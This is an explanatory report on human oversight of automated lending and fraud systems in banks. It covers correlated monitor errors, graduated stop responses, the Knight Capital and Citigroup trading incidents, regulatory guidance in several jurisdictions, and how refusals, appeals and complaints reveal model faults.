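Monitors can share faults too. Five monitors that read the same incomplete log will all miss the events it omits. If the errors of several equally accurate monitors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five of them cuts the variance of the error to 44% of a single monitor's, and adding more cannot cut it below 30%.

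In Nagaraj and Lee's model, switching half the agents to an AI model without the fault reduces the shared part of an irreversible loss as much as preventing half of the extra dangerous actions the fault causes. Such an AI model may be hard to find, since the research on AI reviewers found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Agents on different models can also fail together if they respond to one another. For example, a fraud agent that reads other agents' notes might clear more alerts because they did. If each agent's losses rise by half of any increase in its peers' average, the average loss doubles.

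The lender can at least avoid updating all its agents at once, if its vendor allows this. If a tenth of them get the new version first and alerts are assigned at random, comparing the two groups would reveal a fault in the update before it reached every agent.

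## Who can stop the system, and how fast?

An alarm reduces harm only if a person or an automatic rule acts on it. At the invented lender, the faster CUSUM chart takes about 15 minutes to raise the alarm when the decline rate rises from 25% to 32%. If the extra declines are mistakes, the system wrongly refuses about 90 people in that time. If the analyst on duty then spends two hours looking for a manager authorized to intervene, it refuses another 700. Authorizing the analyst to intervene would therefore prevent far more wrongful refusals than a faster alarm would.

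Effective challenge requires the standing to get a model changed, and for a running system that means the power to stop or restrict it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises a framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026. The framework distinguishes two ways for people to control AI. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the running system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Most of the 5,000 decisions the lender makes each hour can have only the second kind of control. A manager who is entitled to stop the system lacks the practical ability to do so if they are asleep or don't know which command stops it.

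### Responses short of a full stop

A full stop is usually the most expensive response to an alarm. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose four steps for AI agents: closer monitoring, less authority, confinement to a sandbox where the agent's actions have no outside effect, and a controlled shutdown. The lender could use six steps instead of four.

| Response | Example at the lender | Who may order it | Main drawback |
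|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watch | Staff review 800 random files a day instead of 300 | Analyst on duty | The fault continues |
| Slower rate | Approved loans pay out an hour later | Analyst, or an automatic rule | Borrowers wait |
| Narrower authority | The system may no longer approve loans above $10,000 | Duty manager in lending or risk | More work for staff |
| Referral to staff | Underwriters decide all applications from one payroll company's customers | Duty manager in lending or risk | The queue grows |
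| Earlier version | Last week's software makes the decisions | Duty manager, after a test | The old version may have the same fault |
| Full stop | The system makes no decisions | Duty manager in lending or risk, or an automatic limit | Everybody waits |

The lending business and the risk function should each be able to order any of these without the other's consent. Lending staff will often notice a problem first, but unlike the risk function, they have targets to meet. Restarting should be harder than stopping. In the proposal by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, a violation can cut an agent's authority at once, while any increase needs documented human approval and, for important uses, independent validation. The lender could likewise require the risk function's agreement before the system resumes. Otherwise a manager with a growing queue could restart it before anyone had found the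 fault.

Internal audit should not order any of these responses, because it would later have to judge its own decisions. It should check that the stop works, for example by asking for a drill on a Sunday night and timing it. The board should approve the automatic limits in advance. A limit doesn't work if executives raise it when it is breached, as they did at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

### What happens to the applications

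The lender needs a fallback process for the decisions the system no longer makes. Its underwriters can handle the usual 750 referrals an hour, so a full stop would make the queue grow by 4,250 applications an hour. After four hours, 17,000 people would be waiting. The system could clear the backlog once it was running properly again, but the underwriters would need almost 23 hours, even if no new applications arrived.

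Referring only the affected applicants is more realistic, though it also takes staff. The payroll company in the earlier example accounts for 5% of applications, or 250 an hour. About 37 of those would go to underwriters anyway. At three minutes each, the other 213 would need about 11 more people on duty. If the lender doesn't have the extra staff, it should hold these applications until someone has corrected the data.

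Going back to an earlier version helps only if the new version introduced the fault. Last week's software would also read the payroll company's monthly incomes as annual ones. Before switching, staff should test the old version on a few hundred stored applications with known correct results, which should take minutes. They should also test it on some of the day's live applications, since the stored ones won't contain the faulty data.

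Stopping a fraud filter can either let every payment through, including the fraudulent ones (failing open), or hold every payment (failing closed). At the 9,000 transactions a second that Visa's network handled in mid-2026, failing closed for one minute would hold up 540,000 payments. A bank has to choose between the two in advance, and it could choose differently for different payments, letting small card purchases through while holding large transfers to new recipients.

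### What a false stop costs

Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose an alarm suggests that the system is approving bad loans to the payroll company's customers, and staff need an hour to find out whether this is true. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *H* the harm that an hour of a real fault would do, and *C* the cost of an hour's unnecessary stop. Waiting costs *p* × *H* on average. Stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, because if the fault is real the lender would have had to stop anyway. Stopping at once is cheaper when

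*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose the fault would produce 50 bad loans an hour, each losing the lender $1,000, so *H* is $50,000. If stopping everything for an hour drives away 10% of the 3,000 applicants the system would normally approve, and each would have earned the lender $100, *C* is $30,000. The lender should then stop everything only if the chance of a real fault is above 37.5%. Holding only the payroll company's customers cuts *C* to $1,500, which makes the hold worthwhile when the chance is above about 3%. A lender that can only stop everything would therefore have to ignore many alarms that would justify a narrower hold.

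The calculation leaves out the applicants' losses. A false stop may cause a borrower who needs a deposit today to lose a flat. When a fault makes the system refuse good borrowers, the lender loses only its profit on those loans, but the applicants may pay more elsewhere or get no loan at all. A lender that counted only its own losses would therefore be too slow to stop wrongful refusals.

False stops also make later stops less effective, because managers who have been through several will want looser limits. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want banks to measure how often false stops happen and how much delay and lost business they cause, as well as how much harm stopping the system prevents. Their simulations don't show how many false stops are acceptable.

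### Limits and kill switches in trading

Securities firms have the longest experience of supervising machines that act faster than people can. Their rules rely first on limits that software enforces before an order reaches the market. The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

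The European Union's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, and Britain has kept its own version. It has several layers:

- **Before an order goes out**, software must block prices outside a set range, unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages. A throttle counts how often a trading strategy has run and disables the system at a preset number until a designated employee turns it back on.
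- **During trading**, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch in real time. The independent staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
- **In an emergency**, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. RTS 6 calls this "kill functionality".

The five-second limit applies only to the alert. RTS 6 requires a process for responding to the alert "as soon as possible". The lender makes about seven decisions in five seconds, far too few to show a change in its approval rate, so the limit would make sense for the lender only for single events, such as a payout above the permitted maximum.

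The kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. Firms must therefore be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market, have a plan for the positions it leaves behind, and test these arrangements every year. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, since otherwise they could stop a faulty algorithm only by stopping all of them.

A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it, so the trader can't override the block alone.

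Many firms rent their trading software. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets authority, recommends contracts that let a firm suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. It also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change its kill-switch logic. A bank that rents an AI agent needs the same right to suspend it, and can secure that right by controlling the agent's access to the bank's payment and case systems.

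### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes because software had been installed incorrectly. Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

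The fault began with old code in Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 staff moved the part that counted the shares already traded and stopped the function once an order was full, and nobody tested what remained. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers' orders were full and produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

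From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

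Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have taken effect in about a second. The staff's monitoring screen raised no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted positions came from.

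Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. To fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis, and an unnecessary stop would have lost Knight some customers' business for the morning. A bank should therefore write down in advance when staff must stop a system before investigating the fault.

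Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight added controls to the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

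### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading business had more controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. This created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the incident.

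The order system had hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and soft blocks, which a trader can. It listed 711 warnings of both kinds in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A data feed was down, so the system had multiplied the number of units by a default price of −1, and the field the trader had used to check the order showed a misleading −58,000,000, close to what the trader expected. A second window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

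Hard blocks on individual shares had stopped $248 billion by then. The trading algorithm rejected another $7 billion and suspended orders for $163 billion as it ran. It was also set to spread the sales over the day, which slowed them. In about 14 minutes the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
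| 08:48 | The desk that monitors such orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings |
| 08:56:40–08:56:46 | The system produces 284 alerts about large orders |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position and starts to investigate |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk, then waits four hours to follow up |

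The alerts appeared within six seconds, but nobody acted on them. The covering desk, which usually watched clients' orders, phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, without connecting the fall to the alerts on its own system. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. The trader found the mistake before either team did, then took another three and a half minutes to cancel the order, about a quarter of the total time the order was running.

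Citigroup's London desk lacked a hard limit on the total value of an order, and this mattered more than all the alerts. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order before any share was sold. The bank's New York desk had used one since 2013. London got one 11 days after the error, set at $4 billion, but that is still 69 times the sale the trader intended, so ordinary mistakes can still get through.

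Limits also go out of date. The algorithm suspended trading in a share if its price moved more than a set percentage from where it was when the order began. In March 2020 staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. A temporary change to a limit should expire automatically unless the risk function renews it.

An intervention can do damage if the person making it sees only part of the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier case, from May 2018, in which Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Monitoring staff split the purchase and sent an order for 2 million shares, but didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. Their software didn't link the two orders or rank alerts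 by size. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

Between 2018 and 2022, the regulator and Citigroup's own risk and compliance staff repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in the firm's trading controls. Citigroup fixed a large majority of the problems its internal reviews identified, but the limit was still missing in 2022. Other firms have similar gaps. ESMA's 2024 review of controls found that most firms had them but that practices were "not always robust". FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, reports that some firms set unreasonable thresholds and some rely on suppliers' controls without understanding them.

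### Where lending and fraud differ

A trading firm can recognise many bad orders before sending them, because they are far too large, far from the market price or repeated too often, but a wrongly declined loan looks like any other declined loan. Hard limits would therefore protect the lender only against gross failures. Assuming an average loan of $10,000, the lender normally approves $5 million every ten minutes. If the system began approving everybody, a cap of $6.5 million every ten minutes would stop it after about eight minutes. The cap would not catch the mismatched credit scores described earlier, because they left total lending unchanged.

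Such limits suit fraud systems better. A bank could cap the number of accounts its filter may freeze in an hour and send any further cases to staff. A cap would have slowed Wells Fargo's faulty filter. It would also slow the bank's response to a real wave of fraud, so the staff on duty need the authority to raise it for a few hours.

The two trading firms also had strong reasons to stop, since they were losing their own money and could see the losses on their screens within minutes. When a lender wrongly refuses people, the mistake mainly harms those people, and the lender's staff don't see the harm on a screen. A duty manager may hesitate to halt a profitable system to protect them, so the lender should set the threshold for action beforehand and make the response automatic where it can.

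On the other hand, a lender can repair more of the damage than Knight, which could not take back its 4 million trades. Most applicants who were wrongly refused a loan would still welcome it a day late. To find them, the lender has to record which software version and data produced each decision. It can then rerun every application from the faulty period and contact the people it should have approved.

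## What do bank supervisors and the law require?

No US federal rule specifies how a bank should challenge an automated system. Federal agencies have issued guidance on conventional models and a framework for examiners reviewing AI agents, but neither is enforceable. Banks' binding duties come mostly from laws that protect applicants.

### How far the American guidance reaches

SR 26-2, the guidance that replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies let smaller banks set their own practices, unless their models are unusually numerous or complex or their business goes beyond community banking. The hypothetical lender would be large enough. It approves $720 million a day at an average of $10,000 a loan, so it would lend $30 billion in about six weeks if every borrower took the money.

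The guidance covers the lender's credit score, even if the developers built it with machine learning. It doesn't cover the fraud agent or a fixed rule that declines everyone who has moved house in the past year, though such a rule could wrongly refuse more people than the score does.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded slightly more cautiously, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". The added word makes little difference, because all three agencies can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

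That power depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to limit the term largely to practices likely to materially harm a bank's finances. A final rule followed in August 2026, according to the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

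SR 26-2 also defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences generally. The narrower definition clearly covers a model that approves bad loans. It is less suited to a model that refuses thousands of good borrowers, which costs the lender only the profit on their loans unless the refusals also break a consumer law or the lender has to pay compensation.

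### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, which gives its examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence" (OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026)). The term is the OCC's new name for AI, taken from an executive order published in October, and includes ordinary systems that are no more intelligent than people. The framework is most relevant to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out.

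The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks don't have to assess themselves against it, define a separate appetite for AI risk or treat AI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster still considers it a useful guide to what examiners may look at, and a bank that expects an examination will probably read it that way.

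The main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. By that reasoning, the lender's fraud agent, which can clear an alert that was holding up a loan, needs stricter control than a more advanced system that summarises policy manuals.

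The level of human involvement may depend on the consequences of a decision, the system's autonomy, whether the bank can reverse the result, and the volume of decisions. High volume favours having a person monitor the system rather than approve each decision, but it also increases the harm a fault can do before anyone intervenes. The lender could have a person approve its 40 largest loans each day and monitor the rest, with automatic limits on payouts it can't recover.

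The OCC's examiners may also consider whether monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The lender's hourly approval rate measures only average performance. It would hardly change if the system merged the credit records of 12 people a day, so the lender would also need rules that flag contradictory records.

The OCC groups the framework's "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" component with testing, documentation and vendor risk under assurance, which means evidence that controls still work. In the April guidance, effective challenge also involves getting the model changed. The OCC suggests high-consequence uses may need more independent validation. It also lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to how quickly a system changes and how much it relies on outside models. This makes sense for an agent whose vendor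 updates it every month, since an annual review would be out of date within a month. But a bank could cite this flexibility to justify letting the agent's developers do most of the testing.

### The missing request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2 in April, they planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC. The OCC's bulletins up to 2 December contain no such request, though they include one for comments on third-party risk. The agencies last asked about AI in March 2021 (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning*, 2021), before banks had generative AI systems like today's.

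Meanwhile, supervisors have been asking banks how they use AI. The questions, both written and spoken, came without instructions on what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

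State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further in public. Their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of those banks are small, though, and the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, wants lighter requirements for smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*).

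### Room to adapt, or a gap?

Bankers disagree about why it matters that SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI. The American Banker opinion column *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) treats the exclusion as room to adapt. It argues that nobody can fully validate a system before use if the vendor keeps updating it and staff keep finding new uses for it, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. It adds that such rules could stop a bank from using AI against criminals who already use it, so waiting for validation might be the greater risk.

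Another column, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework didn't suit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. With several agents in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, and it may be unclear who is accountable. The column proposes testing whether a bank could immediately name the person responsible for each agent in its critical processes.

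Both columns expect banks to control their agents despite the gap, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies said so in a footnote. The OCC's November framework has since narrowed the gap for the banks it supervises. But validators need standing within a bank to challenge an agent effectively, and one who wants to stop a profitable agent still can't cite a federal standard that it fails. This probably makes the gap a bigger problem inside a bank than the first column suggests.

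### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the European Union

| Text | Who it covers | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (United States) | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Guidance, not enforceable | In use since April 2026 |
| SS1/23 (Britain) | Banks approved to calculate capital with their own models | Supervisory expectations | In effect since May 2024 |
| E-23 (Canada) | All federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory guideline | Final; takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
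| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | All financial institutions | Guidelines, without the force of law | Consultation closed in January 2026; 12-month transition proposed |
| AI Act, Article 14 (European Union) | High-risk AI, including credit scoring of individuals | Law, with fines | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |

Britain's text comes closest to the American idea of effective challenge. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, expects validation to provide independent and effective challenge throughout a model's use. A named senior manager must be accountable for the bank's whole framework. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that affect important decisions. SR 26-2 excludes such rules.

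Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a secondary source, reports that some British firms at Bank of England roundtables in February 2026 called traditional validation unsustainable as agents multiply. They also said agents undermine the idea of a human in the loop, and they preferred testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms have a financial interest in this view because they would have to pay for the validation, but the difficulty of reviewing thousands of decisions an hour supports it.

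Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, so Canadian banks can't treat them separately from other models. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority (MAS) proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and AI agents. The proposed timetable would give institutions until at least early 2027 to comply. MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risks.

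Unlike the others, Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the design of the AI system itself. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. This covers much of what a person on the loop needs, without requiring anyone to approve each credit decision. Fraud detection is outside the high-risk category for credit scoring, so these duties might not apply to the lender's fraud agent.

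*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises EU lawmakers for assuming that human oversight works, without giving evidence or defining what oversight requires. The lawmakers left the definition largely to standards bodies. This is a serious weakness for a lender that makes 5,000 decisions an hour, because a person with a screen and a stop button could appear to satisfy Article 14 but have no realistic chance of noticing a fault. The postponement to December 2027 at least gives the standards bodies more time to specify how to test whether oversight works.

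### Where disparate impact stands

US federal law on unequal results has weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, after proposing the change in November 2025. The Bureau reads the Act as forbidding intentional discrimination but not neutral practices with unequal effects. The OCC had already told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. The OCC's instruction removes much of the pressure on banks to run fair-lending tests, since the compliance staff interviewed by Black and colleagues said examinations mattered more than lawsuits.

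In 2026 the OCC also rescinded its Fair Housing Home Loan Data System rule and a joint statement on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach disadvantaged groups.

A lender would still be unwise to stop testing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its regulations on such claims, but it can't overturn the court's reading of the statute. For other loans, private plaintiffs can argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and courts don't have to accept the Bureau's view.

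States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Earnest, a student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general had alleged that Earnest's underwriting model produced unequal results by race and that the company had failed to test for them. One of the model's inputs was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. As with the thin-file penalty, Earnest could have applied the model correctly in every refusal.

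### Reasons for a refusal

Even good statistics don't explain why a lender's system refused a particular applicant. Under Regulation B, an American lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards isn't enough.

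The official commentary suggests one way to find the reasons for a points-based score. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who passed at or just above the cut-off, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose the cut-off is 158 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 55 | 60 | 5 |
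| Income | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 32 | 7 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 160 | 40 |

The main reason is income, followed by length of credit history. If the applicant earns $60,000 a year, a letter that gives low income as the reason will look odd, and a phone call may reveal that the system recorded the applicant's monthly income of $5,000 as annual income. With the correct figure, the applicant would get 55 points for income instead of 15, reach a total of 160 and qualify for the loan.

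A complex model does not assign points to each input, so the lender must estimate how much each one contributed to the score. Different estimation methods can give different principal reasons for the same refusal. The lender should therefore test its reasons as well as its decisions, for example by correcting the stated factor in stored applications and checking whether the score rises as expected.

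### The right to a human decision

Regulation B gives applicants a right to reasons but no right to have a person reconsider the decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

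The EU's Court of Justice extended this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about the applicant, who then asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the bureau would not count as having decided and the lender couldn't explain the score.

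Under the ruling, if an underwriter almost always follows the score, the score may still fall under Article 22 even though the underwriter signs off on the decision. In their guidance, the EU's data protection authorities say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, which resembles effective challenge applied to one case.

In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. The court held that the applicant was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Britain loosened its own version of Article 22 in 2025, but people there can still contest significant automated decisions and obtain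 human intervention.

Lenders need staff to honor these rights, but far fewer than they would need to check every decision. If 1% of the 30,000 people whom the invented lender declines each day asked for a review, it would receive 300 requests a day. At 20 minutes each, these would take 100 hours, or the work of about 20 full-time employees. Reviewing every decision for three minutes would require 1,200 employees.

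### Complaints and appeals as evidence about the model

Complaints can reveal faults the lender's monitors were not set up to find. Suppose one declined applicant in 1,000 normally complains, so the lender gets 30 complaints a day, one or two of them from customers of the payroll company in the earlier example. If the income mix-up makes the system decline another 2,400 of those customers a day, and 1% of them complain, the lender will get 24 more complaints a day, nearly all about income and all from people paid through the same company. Staff who read them together should find the cause within a day, even if nobody was watching that company's approval rate.

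For validators to learn from appeals, the lender has to record the reason it gave for each refusal and the result of any appeal. The complaints team should report any patterns to the validators, who can then check similar cases. A high reversal rate for one stated reason is especially useful. If staff normally reverse 8% of refusals on appeal but 40% of those based on income, the validators know to examine the income input first.

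Complaints are a poor measure of how common errors are, because the people who complain are not a random sample. Some wrongly refused applicants don't know they can appeal, and others go to another lender. Complaints also reveal factual errors more readily than design flaws. An applicant can spot a wrong income figure, but someone refused because of a thin credit file may accept that reason without knowing that the bank penalises thin files too heavily. A drop in complaints could also mean that refusal letters have become less informative.

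When an appeal succeeds, the lender should also look for other people with the same problem. On a day when 24 of the payroll company's customers complain about the income error, another 2,376 have been wrongly refused and have not complained.
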